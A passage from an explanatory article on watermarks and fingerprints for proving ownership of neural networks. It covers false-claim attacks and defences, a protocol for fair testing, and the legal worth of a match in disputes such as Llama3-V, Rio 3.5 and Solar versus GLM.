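A timestamped commitment stops the forger from deriving a secret from the finished model. To make one, the owner joins her secret to a long random string, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. Without the random string, anyone could find a label from ten classes by hashing all ten. Adi and colleagues commit to each trigger image and each label separately, so the owner can reveal some and keep the rest secret. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) allows a shorter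 commitment to a single secret key, from which a program regenerates the whole trigger set.

Yao and colleagues take away the forger's freedom in a different way. In their scheme, NeuralMark, the message is itself the hash of the key matrix:

b = H(K)

If the message must be a hash of the key matrix K, a forger who adjusts one number in K to correct a bit also changes the hash and has to match a new message. He can only guess whole keys and check each one. Generating K from a secret would not be enough on its own, because he could read whatever bits K gives and call them his message.

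NeuralMark uses 256 bits and requires 226 to match, which a guessed key achieves about once in 10³⁸ tries. In experiments, ten forged marks matched 49% of the bits on average. The message also selects which weights carry the mark, so a thief who embeds his own message mostly changes other weights. When Yao and colleagues overwrote a mark at 1,000 times the original strength, all of NeuralMark's bits survived on one pair of image datasets, compared with 54% for Uchida's method.

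*FedSOV* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) adds digital signatures to watermarks for models that several parties train together. The watermark message is a hash of the parties' public keys, and each party proves its claim by signing with its private key. Someone who learns the message during one dispute still can't sign for it in a later one.

A thief can also train a second mark into a stolen copy, so that his key matches a mark he really embedded. Yao and colleagues point out that the owner can give the judge a version that carries only her mark, while the thief can't produce one that carries only his unless he has managed to remove hers. This test doesn't help against an invented key. The owner's copy and the stolen one have the same weights, so the forger's columns for w extract his mark equally well from both.

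| Defence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamped commitment | Keys invented after the commitment | Keys prepared earlier to fit many models |
| Message tied to the key by a hash | Fitting a key to given weights | A second mark trained into a stolen copy |
| Digital signature | Reuse of a message learned in an earlier dispute | Removal of the mark |
| Owner's copy without the rival's mark | A rival who added his mark but left hers in place | Invented keys, which fit her copy too |

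### Evidence prepared in advance

A timestamp doesn't help if the accuser prepares evidence that will fit models nobody has trained yet. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed how to do this. They first put 16 watermarking and fingerprinting schemes into one general form. An ownership claim consists of a set of inputs, the answers that go with them, any extra information the scheme needs, and a timestamped commitment to all of this together with the accuser's identity and model. The judge accepts the claim if it passes four checks:

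1. The accuser's own model gives the committed answers to enough of the inputs.
2. The suspect model does so too.
3. The commitment matches what the accuser has handed over.
4. Its timestamp is earlier than that of any commitment the suspect's developer made.

The accuser passes all four by using adversarial examples that transfer, meaning that they fool many networks in the same way. He trains a model of his own and several others like it, on data similar to what a future rival would use. Then he alters each image to increase

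loss of his model + average loss of the other models

where the loss is high if a model gives the wrong label. No pixel may change by more than 16, on a scale that normally runs to 255. He commits to the altered images and their wrong labels and waits for a competitor to appear. If the scheme requires particular wrong labels, he pushes all the models towards those instead.

Adi and colleagues proved that nobody can prepare a valid key for unknown models in advance. They assumed that a model labels meaningless inputs at random and mislabels meaningful ones no more often than usual. These assumptions are reasonable for inputs chosen without malice, but not for images that an accuser has altered to cause mistakes.

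How many matches the judge demands makes some difference. Liu and colleagues compare three ways of setting the threshold, all of which the judge has to apply before seeing any claim:

- The **independent** threshold is the highest score among models that the judge trains independently. It is low, so copies rarely escape but false claims are easy.
- The **extracted** threshold is the lowest score among copies that the judge makes of a marked model. It makes false claims harder, but a thief who alters his copy slightly may fall below it.
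- The **mixed** threshold is the average score over both groups.

In the main test, the accuser's model and the suspect model had different designs and training data. The table shows the share of 100 prepared inputs on which the innocent suspect gave the accuser's answer, with the mixed and extracted thresholds in brackets. The ImageNet classifiers distinguished ten classes, and Rekognition is Amazon's commercial face-analysis service.

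| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 94% (29%, 48%) | 73% (24%, 32%) | 68% (42%, 59%) |
| EWE | 69% (33%, 64%) | 88% (38%, 63%) | 68% (3%, 2%) |
| DAWN | 69% (39%, 76%) | 88% (43%, 82%) | 68% (26%, 45%) |
| Images with a hidden trigger | 94% (62%, 100%) | 73% (65%, 100%) | 68% (56%, 56%) |
| Adversarial images meant to fool only copies | 94% (58%, 87%) | 73% (30%, 46%) | 68% (29%, 36%) |

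Every false claim passed the mixed threshold. Only three failed the extracted threshold, and for two of those the threshold was 100%, which almost any altered copy would also fail to reach. The binomial threshold for random labels does not prevent false claims either, because the accuser chose each image and its label together.

Dataset inference was no better at resisting false claims, and it flags some independent models as stolen even when nobody cheats. The accuser alters his own training images so that any network can classify them unusually easily, which makes them look like training data. On Rekognition, this raised the test's normalised score from 0 to 99.9%, against a mixed threshold of 14.1%.

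The attack takes little computing time. On CIFAR-10, preparing it took a little over three hours on one graphics processor, with 18 minutes for each of ten extra models and 14 minutes to alter the images. The accuser's model can also be less accurate than the suspect's. One with 75% accuracy was enough to beat every mixed threshold against a suspect model with 86.3%. The accuser does need data resembling the suspect's, so a developer who trains on rare or private data is probably safer.

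### What the remedies cost

The judge can test the accuser's inputs on independently trained models and reject the claim if those models also look stolen. Liu and colleagues consider this more effective than asking the accuser for a cryptographic proof that he followed the scheme. Such a proof can't show that he picked his starting images honestly, and for fingerprints it would have to cover the whole training of his model, which would take far too much computation. The judge has to pay for the extra models and limit the number of claims, because an accuser who files many could learn how those models behave and design inputs that pass the test.

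This check also depends on the timestamp. Without one, the accuser can query the suspect model first and build inputs that fool only that model. The check would then flag the suspect model as stolen, even if it was not, and clear the judge's models. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp when they wrote.

Alternatively, the judge can make the trigger set. For a watermark, the owner would have to involve the judge before releasing each model, though most models never end up in a dispute. For a fingerprint found in an unaltered model, the judge can make the trigger set once there is a dispute, and the owner only has to commit to the model. Neither approach works for DAWN, whose trigger set comes from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can tamper with the training data beforehand. DAWN's customers could sign their queries, but a customer might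 collude with the accuser.

A suspect model's developer can guard against a false claim with adversarial training, which takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the accuser's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The reduced score is still above the mixed threshold of 29% for abstract images, so the false claim would succeed under that scheme.

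For planted trigger sets, a less demanding rule would let the judge supply only the labels. The owner commits to her images, the judge draws a random label for each, and she then trains the model on the labeled images. With ten classes, an independent model matches each label with probability 1/10, however misleading the images are, because the accuser had to choose them before the labels were drawn. The judge has to record every draw, or an accuser could repeat the procedure until he got labels that the independent model happened to match.

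A secret key that generates both images and labels gives less protection, even if the accuser commits to it early. An ordinary network may put nearly all noise images into one class. An accuser who guesses that class can try keys on his own computer until 28 of a key's 100 labels are that class. This would take about three million keys, and the chosen key would pass a test with a nominal false-positive rate of one in a million.

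### Targeted fingerprints and language models

Some fingerprints compare the suspect's outputs with those of the owner's model without requiring any particular answer. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, attack these by making the images too easy. The accuser alters each image to make his own model more confident of the correct label, and other good models then agree with it. For a method called ModelDiff, tested on classifiers of dog breeds, this reduced the average distance between independent models and the accuser's from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies. The attack was less convincing against another method, Zest, where the distance for independent models fell to 0.114, still above the 0.095 average for real copies.

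FIT-Print requires the owner to register a target in advance, such as a small logo of 256 black and white squares. She then alters a set of test images until her model's responses reproduce the logo. The judge accepts up to 80 wrong squares, a limit that a random pattern would meet less than once in a billion tries. In tests, the method recognised all 48 copies and flagged none of the 144 independent cases. It also resisted an accuser who used independent models as well as his own when altering his images.

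The judge should draw the registered target at random, because an accuser who chose it could make false claims. In one version, a bit is 1 if the model's responses to the altered image and the original have a cosine similarity of at least 0.924. An accuser could register a target of all ones and leave his images unaltered. The similarity would then be exactly 1 in every model, so he could claim any of them. Even with a random target, Shao and colleagues offer no formal proof against false claims, and the results for EWE and DAWN show that images can push independent classifiers towards particular wrong labels.

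For language models, *SELF* describes a false-claim attack on HuRef, a white-box method that computes a fingerprint from a model's weights and the embeddings of some input tokens. By choosing the tokens, an accuser made Qwen1.5-7B look closely related to Llama2-7B, an unrelated model. SELF computes its fingerprint from the weights alone, so an accuser has no inputs to choose.

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* uses multiple-choice prompts that avoid questions all well-informed models would answer the same way, but it selects them by a margin computed only on the owner's model. A dishonest accuser could therefore collect the prompts that an honest owner discards because they push unrelated models towards the chosen letter, and his margins would look just as good.

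Chain & Hash stops an accuser from choosing answers freely, but it requires only two matches out of ten. A dishonest accuser could write questions that tell the model to begin its reply with an opening from his registered list, then change them a letter at a time until the hash assigned the right openings to two of them. This would take about 1,500 tries, and nearly any chatbot that follows instructions would then produce the two matches. A judge would spot such crude questions, but might need to run subtler ones on unrelated models to catch them.

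*iSeal* (2025) has the owner train her model to respond to encrypted prompts that only the judge, not the accuser, holds and sends. A model passes only if it was trained with the right secret encoder. This also stops a thief who sees a prompt during a dispute from sharing it with others so that they can train their models not to respond to it. The owner has to add the mark before release, and both sides have to trust the judge with the secrets.

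### Proving a match without showing the key

A zero-knowledge proof would let an owner use the same key in many disputes without disclosing it. It is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, apply it to the hidden-layer mark of DeepSigns:

1. A trusted party sets up two keys for the calculation, one for making proofs and one for checking them.
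2. The owner reads the mark from the suspect model in the usual way, running her secret images only as far as the marked layer.
3. Her program produces a short proof that the bit error rate is below a public limit.
4. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proof, without contacting her again.

A ZKROWNN proof keeps the images, matrix, message and choice of layer secret, but not the suspect model's weights, so ZKROWNN needs white-box access. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), however, describes such proofs as hiding the model's details too.

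Checking is fast, and the proof is tiny. These are the costs for a 32-bit mark:

| | Small network, MNIST | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Making the proof | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Size of the checking key | 16 MB | 35 KB |
| Checking the proof | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

Both marks are in the first hidden layer, which keeps the calculation short. DeepSigns usually marks the second-to-last layer, so a proof for it would have to cover nearly the whole network. The first layer of the MNIST network has about 400,000 weights, while language models have billions.

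The more serious limitation is that Sheybani and colleagues assume an honest prover. The proof shows that someone knows a matrix and a message that fit the model, and the forger who has w also knows both. He could make a valid proof for a model he never trained, without anyone seeing his matrix. The calculation therefore also has to check that the secret inputs match a commitment made before the suspect model existed. Adi and colleagues recommend a kind of commitment that works efficiently inside such proofs. Secrecy still makes it harder for a judge to notice misleading images, so the judge should also ask for proofs on unrelated models.

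### A protocol for a fair test

1. **Commit.** Before releasing her model, the owner publishes a timestamped commitment to the model, her identity, her secret inputs and answers, and the rule for counting a match. If she is planting a trigger set, the judge draws the labels after she has committed to the images.

2. **Appoint a neutral tester.** When a dispute arises, both sides agree on someone to open the commitment and send all the queries. The tester uses ordinary accounts, so that the suspect's operator can't treat the test differently from other traffic. The owner opens only as many inputs as the test needs.

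3. **Fix the threshold.** The tester does this before anyone queries the suspect. With 100 random labels and ten classes, 28 matches keep the false-positive rate below one in a million. An owner who has already checked 1,000 services should allow for that, since her chance of at least one false match could be as high as one in a thousand.

4. **Test unrelated models.** The tester picks models for the same task and keeps the choice secret from the accuser. The owner's model should pass and the unrelated ones should fail. If the accuser's inputs would fool one in five comparable models, a sample of 30 would reveal this 99.9% of the time.

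5. **Test the suspect.** The tester sends the same inputs with the same settings, once, and keeps a record of every answer. Repeating the test with new inputs after a disappointing result would give the accuser extra chances.

6. **Report the p-value.** The report should include the number of matches, the scores of the unrelated models and the number of other suspects the owner has checked. If the judge drew the labels at random, 54 matches out of 100 give a p-value below 1 in 10²⁷. If the accuser chose the answers himself, that calculation isn't valid, and the tester can only rank the suspect among the unrelated models. A suspect that scores higher than all 30 then has a p-value of 1/31, or about 0.03, and reaching 0.001 would take 999 unrelated models.

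## What a match is worth in a dispute

A neutral tester may report that a suspect model gave 54 of an owner's 100 planted labels, which an independent model would almost never do. The result shows that the suspect model is not independent of the owner's. To win a legal claim, the owner also has to prove that she holds a right in her model, that someone infringed that right, and that the defendant is responsible.

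### From a match to a defendant

Two models can be related without either being a copy of the other. Miqu and many other models descend from Llama 2, so comparing the weights of any two of them would show a link. If the owner committed to a watermark before release, finding it in the other model mostly rules out a shared ancestor as the explanation, because the ancestor wouldn't carry it. Without a watermark, the owner needs other evidence of who copied whom, such as release dates or training records.

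A match doesn't show who stole the model. A company that downloaded leaked weights in good faith would have a matching model, just as the thief would. A serial number in the watermark can identify the customer whose copy leaked, but not the employee who leaked it.

A p-value is also not the figure that a civil court needs. Common-law courts generally decide civil claims on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether copying is more likely than not. That depends on what else the court knows about the defendant. Suppose a test catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags one independent model in 1,000, so that a positive result multiplies the odds of copying by 900:

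| Chance of copying before the test | After a positive result | After a positive result, if the test wrongly flags only one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (a model picked from a hosting site) | 47% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 (a rival who hired the owner's engineer) | 99% | 99.999% |

Evidence that the defendant had access to the model matters as much as the match with the weaker test, but hardly matters with the stronger one. This is a good reason to plant enough responses to reach a very low false-positive rate.

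### Rights an owner can rely on

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. Weights on a company's own servers can qualify, but published weights can't. The claimant must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly, for example through theft or a breach of confidence. Independent derivation and reverse engineering don't count as improper. A strong match can rebut a claim of independent derivation, but it doesn't show how the defendant got the weights.

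In a case about industrial compressors, China's Supreme People's Court inferred from matching data that a rival had used the claimants' trade secrets, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. The claimants used eight documents supplied with the rival's machines to show that its performance data matched theirs. The rival couldn't explain why its product codes followed the claimants' naming system, and it had admitted an earlier theft of the same secrets. The court awarded about 166 million yuan. The match was strong evidence partly because nobody disputed that the rival had already had access to the secrets.

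The owner of an openly published model usually relies on its licence. According to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), the widely used Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modified versions, but anyone who passes the work on must include the licence, mark changed files and keep the original attribution notices. The owner therefore has to show only that the suspect model derives from hers and that the notices are missing. She doesn't have to prove that the defendant had access to her model, because it was public.

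It is uncertain whether copyright protects a network's weights. In the United States a work needs a human author, and a training program sets the weights, although people choose the data and the design. For the same reason, it is unclear how far a copyright licence can control the weights, though its terms may still be enforceable as a contract.

National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the court held that unfair competition law protected a model's architecture and parameters, but copyright law did not. The case was between Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, and Yiruike, which runs the camera app B612. Douyin had trained the model on artists' drawings to turn users' faces into manga characters, and launched it in June 2020. Yiruike launched a very similar effect seven weeks later.

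The court considered whether Yiruike was likely to have had access to Douyin's model, how closely the structures and parameters matched, and whether there was evidence of independent development. The two models were nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences, so the court found it highly probable that the company had used Douyin's model directly. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court put the case on a list meant to guide other courts.

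Neither account of the ruling mentions a watermark. The comparison required both models' parameters, so an owner who can only query a suspect model would first have to get its parameters, probably through a court order.

### Why distillation is harder to attack

A distilled student contains none of the owner's weights, so the comparison that decided the Beijing case would find no match. Copyright is little help either. Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that if a model's outputs have no human author, and so no copyright, training on them isn't infringement under traditional doctrine. Copyright also doesn't cover methods of operation or other functional processes, and the student mostly copies behaviour.

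A trade-secret claim is harder to make because the owner sells the model's answers to any customer. A defendant can describe distillation as reverse engineering, though that defence would be weaker if they got the answers through deception or a breach of contract. An unfair competition claim may be more promising. The Beijing court objected to a rival saving the cost of collecting data and training a model, and distillation can save the same cost. But the court was ruling on the direct use of parameters.

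The owner's remaining option is to claim a breach of the provider's terms of use. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the six Chinese firms of breaking American providers' terms, and say the firms reached the models through cloud services, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". A contract generally binds only the party that accepted it, so the owner has to connect the student model's developer to particular accounts. A radioactive text watermark can't do this alone, since the developer may have found the marked text on the web. Account logs, payment records or a separate watermark key for suspicious accounts can make that connection.

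The agencies describe distillation itself as a legitimate technique. They ask companies to take three immediate actions, all of which are protective measures rather than lawsuits.

### Disputes that ended in an admission

VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's head, called the leaked Miqu files "a quantised (and watermarked) version" of an old model. He didn't say whether Mistral had used the watermark to find out which customer's copy had leaked. His own statement settled where the model came from. He also wrote that the company had distributed the model "quite openly", which would have made a trade-secret claim harder. On the page where the files appeared, he only suggested that the uploader might consider attribution.

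The evidence in the Llama3-V case was much more detailed. A Hugging Face user, pzc163, reported in a public post that the model's code and configuration matched those of an earlier MiniCPM model, apart from renamed variables. The MiniCPM team then found that the Llama3-V weights ran on MiniCPM's code after the parameters were renamed. Shared code could explain matching file formats, so the team also tested what the model had learned.

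MiniCPM could read a rare ancient Chinese script written on bamboo strips, because the team had scanned and labelled the images itself. It had not published them. The researchers compared several models on about 1,000 such images:

- Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave exactly the same answer 87% of the time. Other pairs of models never agreed.
- Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM 194, and 182 of these were the same images.

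Some images are probably hard for any model, so shared failures alone prove little. But these figures imply that, out of 1,000 images, the models gave the same answer on 870 and were both right on 752, so they gave the same wrong answer on about 118. These identical mistakes are difficult to explain by chance or by similar public training data.

The bamboo images worked like an unplanned fingerprint because the owner had trained her model on data that nobody else could have used. The match showed that Llama3-V was a copy, but not which of its three developers knew. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that two of them apologised and said they would withdraw the model. They said they had failed to check the work of the third, who wrote the code.

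**Rio 3.5.** In June 2026 the Chinese developer Nex accused IplanRIO, the city of Rio de Janeiro's technology company, of publishing a blend of two models as its own. The model's page credited Qwen 3.5, an open model from Alibaba, but not Nex-N2-Pro, which Nex had built on Qwen 3.5. Two descendants of one parent will resemble each other, so Nex subtracted the parent from both and tested whether

Rio − Qwen ≈ α × (Nex − Qwen)

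Suppose a weight is 0.200 in Qwen and 0.300 in Nex. If Rio is a blend with α = 0.57, its weight is 0.257. If IplanRIO had instead started from Qwen and trained its own model, the weight would have moved away from 0.200 by some other amount, and a single α wouldn't fit all the weights. Nex estimated α at between 0.571 and 0.586 in four groups of weights. The cosine similarity between Rio's difference from Qwen and Nex's difference from Qwen, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction, was between 0.984 and 0.993. The blend therefore accounts for roughly 97–99% of the squared difference between Rio and Qwen. The remainder could be rounding or a little further training.

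Nex also asked the model 120 times who it was, without the built-in instruction to call itself Rio. The model answered "Nex" 95 times and never answered "Rio". This is weaker evidence, because a model can pick up another model's name from training data.

AkitaOnRails didn't repeat the weight analysis, but notes that although the analysis came from an interested party, anyone could check it. IplanRIO then acknowledged the merge and apologised on the model's page, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, saying it had uploaded the merged version by mistake instead of a final model with further training. Both source models were under Apache 2.0, so IplanRIO was free to blend them. However, the first release listed only the more permissive MIT licence and left out Nex, which AkitaOnRails considers at least a failure of attribution.

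### When independent models look alike

On 1 January 2026, the head of the South Korean startup Sionic AI accused Upstage, another South Korean startup, of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage was competing in a government project that required models trained from scratch. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the accusation rested on a 96.8% similarity in parts of the LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer.

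The similarity measure was the problem. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and LayerNorm weights are nearly all positive, so their lists point in much the same direction in any model. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although their ups and downs are unrelated. Subtracting the average from each list leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) and (0, −0.1, 0, 0.1), which have a correlation of zero.

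*Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, by the accuser, Sionic AI, redoes the comparison with correlations and adds two controls: INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi, a separate model from Microsoft.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

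Phi was closer to GLM than Solar was by the original measure, though nobody had accused Phi of being a copy. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights, which make up about 0.0002% of the model, can't establish where it came from. The new figures do make it unlikely that Solar is a lightly fine-tuned copy of GLM, since a known copy of that kind kept a correlation of almost exactly 1 with GLM.

Upstage answered the accusation the next day by disclosing the model's whole training record in a public session. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute ended within days, with a public apology and technical verification.

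The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is harder to judge. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights spread in each layer's attention matrices. They got four lists for each model, with one number per layer, and correlated the lists between models. For Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most pairs among 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

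Unrelated models evidently correlate quite strongly on this measure, perhaps because the spread of their weights changes with depth in similar ways. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so 0.927 isn't far outside the range for models that share methods and data. The researchers checked that known derivatives resemble their parents, but that doesn't show how often independent models resemble each other. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, so even if the group had chosen this pair in advance, its having the highest score would be at best a 1-in-66 result.

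The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reports. Such a notice shows that someone reused code, but it doesn't show whether they reused weights. Upstage faced a similar complaint and, according to Digital Today, explained that it had used openly licensed code from Hugging Face so that more people could run its model. Huawei similarly said that it had licensed and marked all open-source parts, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

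Huawei denied that it had continued training another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but that doesn't show it was wrong. The published correlations are strong enough to justify asking Huawei for its training records, but too weak to establish copying.

In these disputes, owners won admissions using shared mistakes, private training data or the weights themselves, and a court relied on matching parameters that the defendant couldn't explain. A planted watermark settled none of the disputes, and how a judge would treat a p-value from one remains largely untested.

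An innocent developer's best protection is a record of the training run. Independent models can look alike because they share data, open-source code or a common design, and it is hard to prove afterwards that neither was copied. A developer who trained from scratch can produce checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) that start from random numbers and improve gradually, along with the data order and the logs. If the run had started from someone else's model, the first checkpoint would already perform well. Records can be forged, so a neutral expert should rerun a short stretch of training between two checkpoints and check whether the resulting weights are nearly the same.
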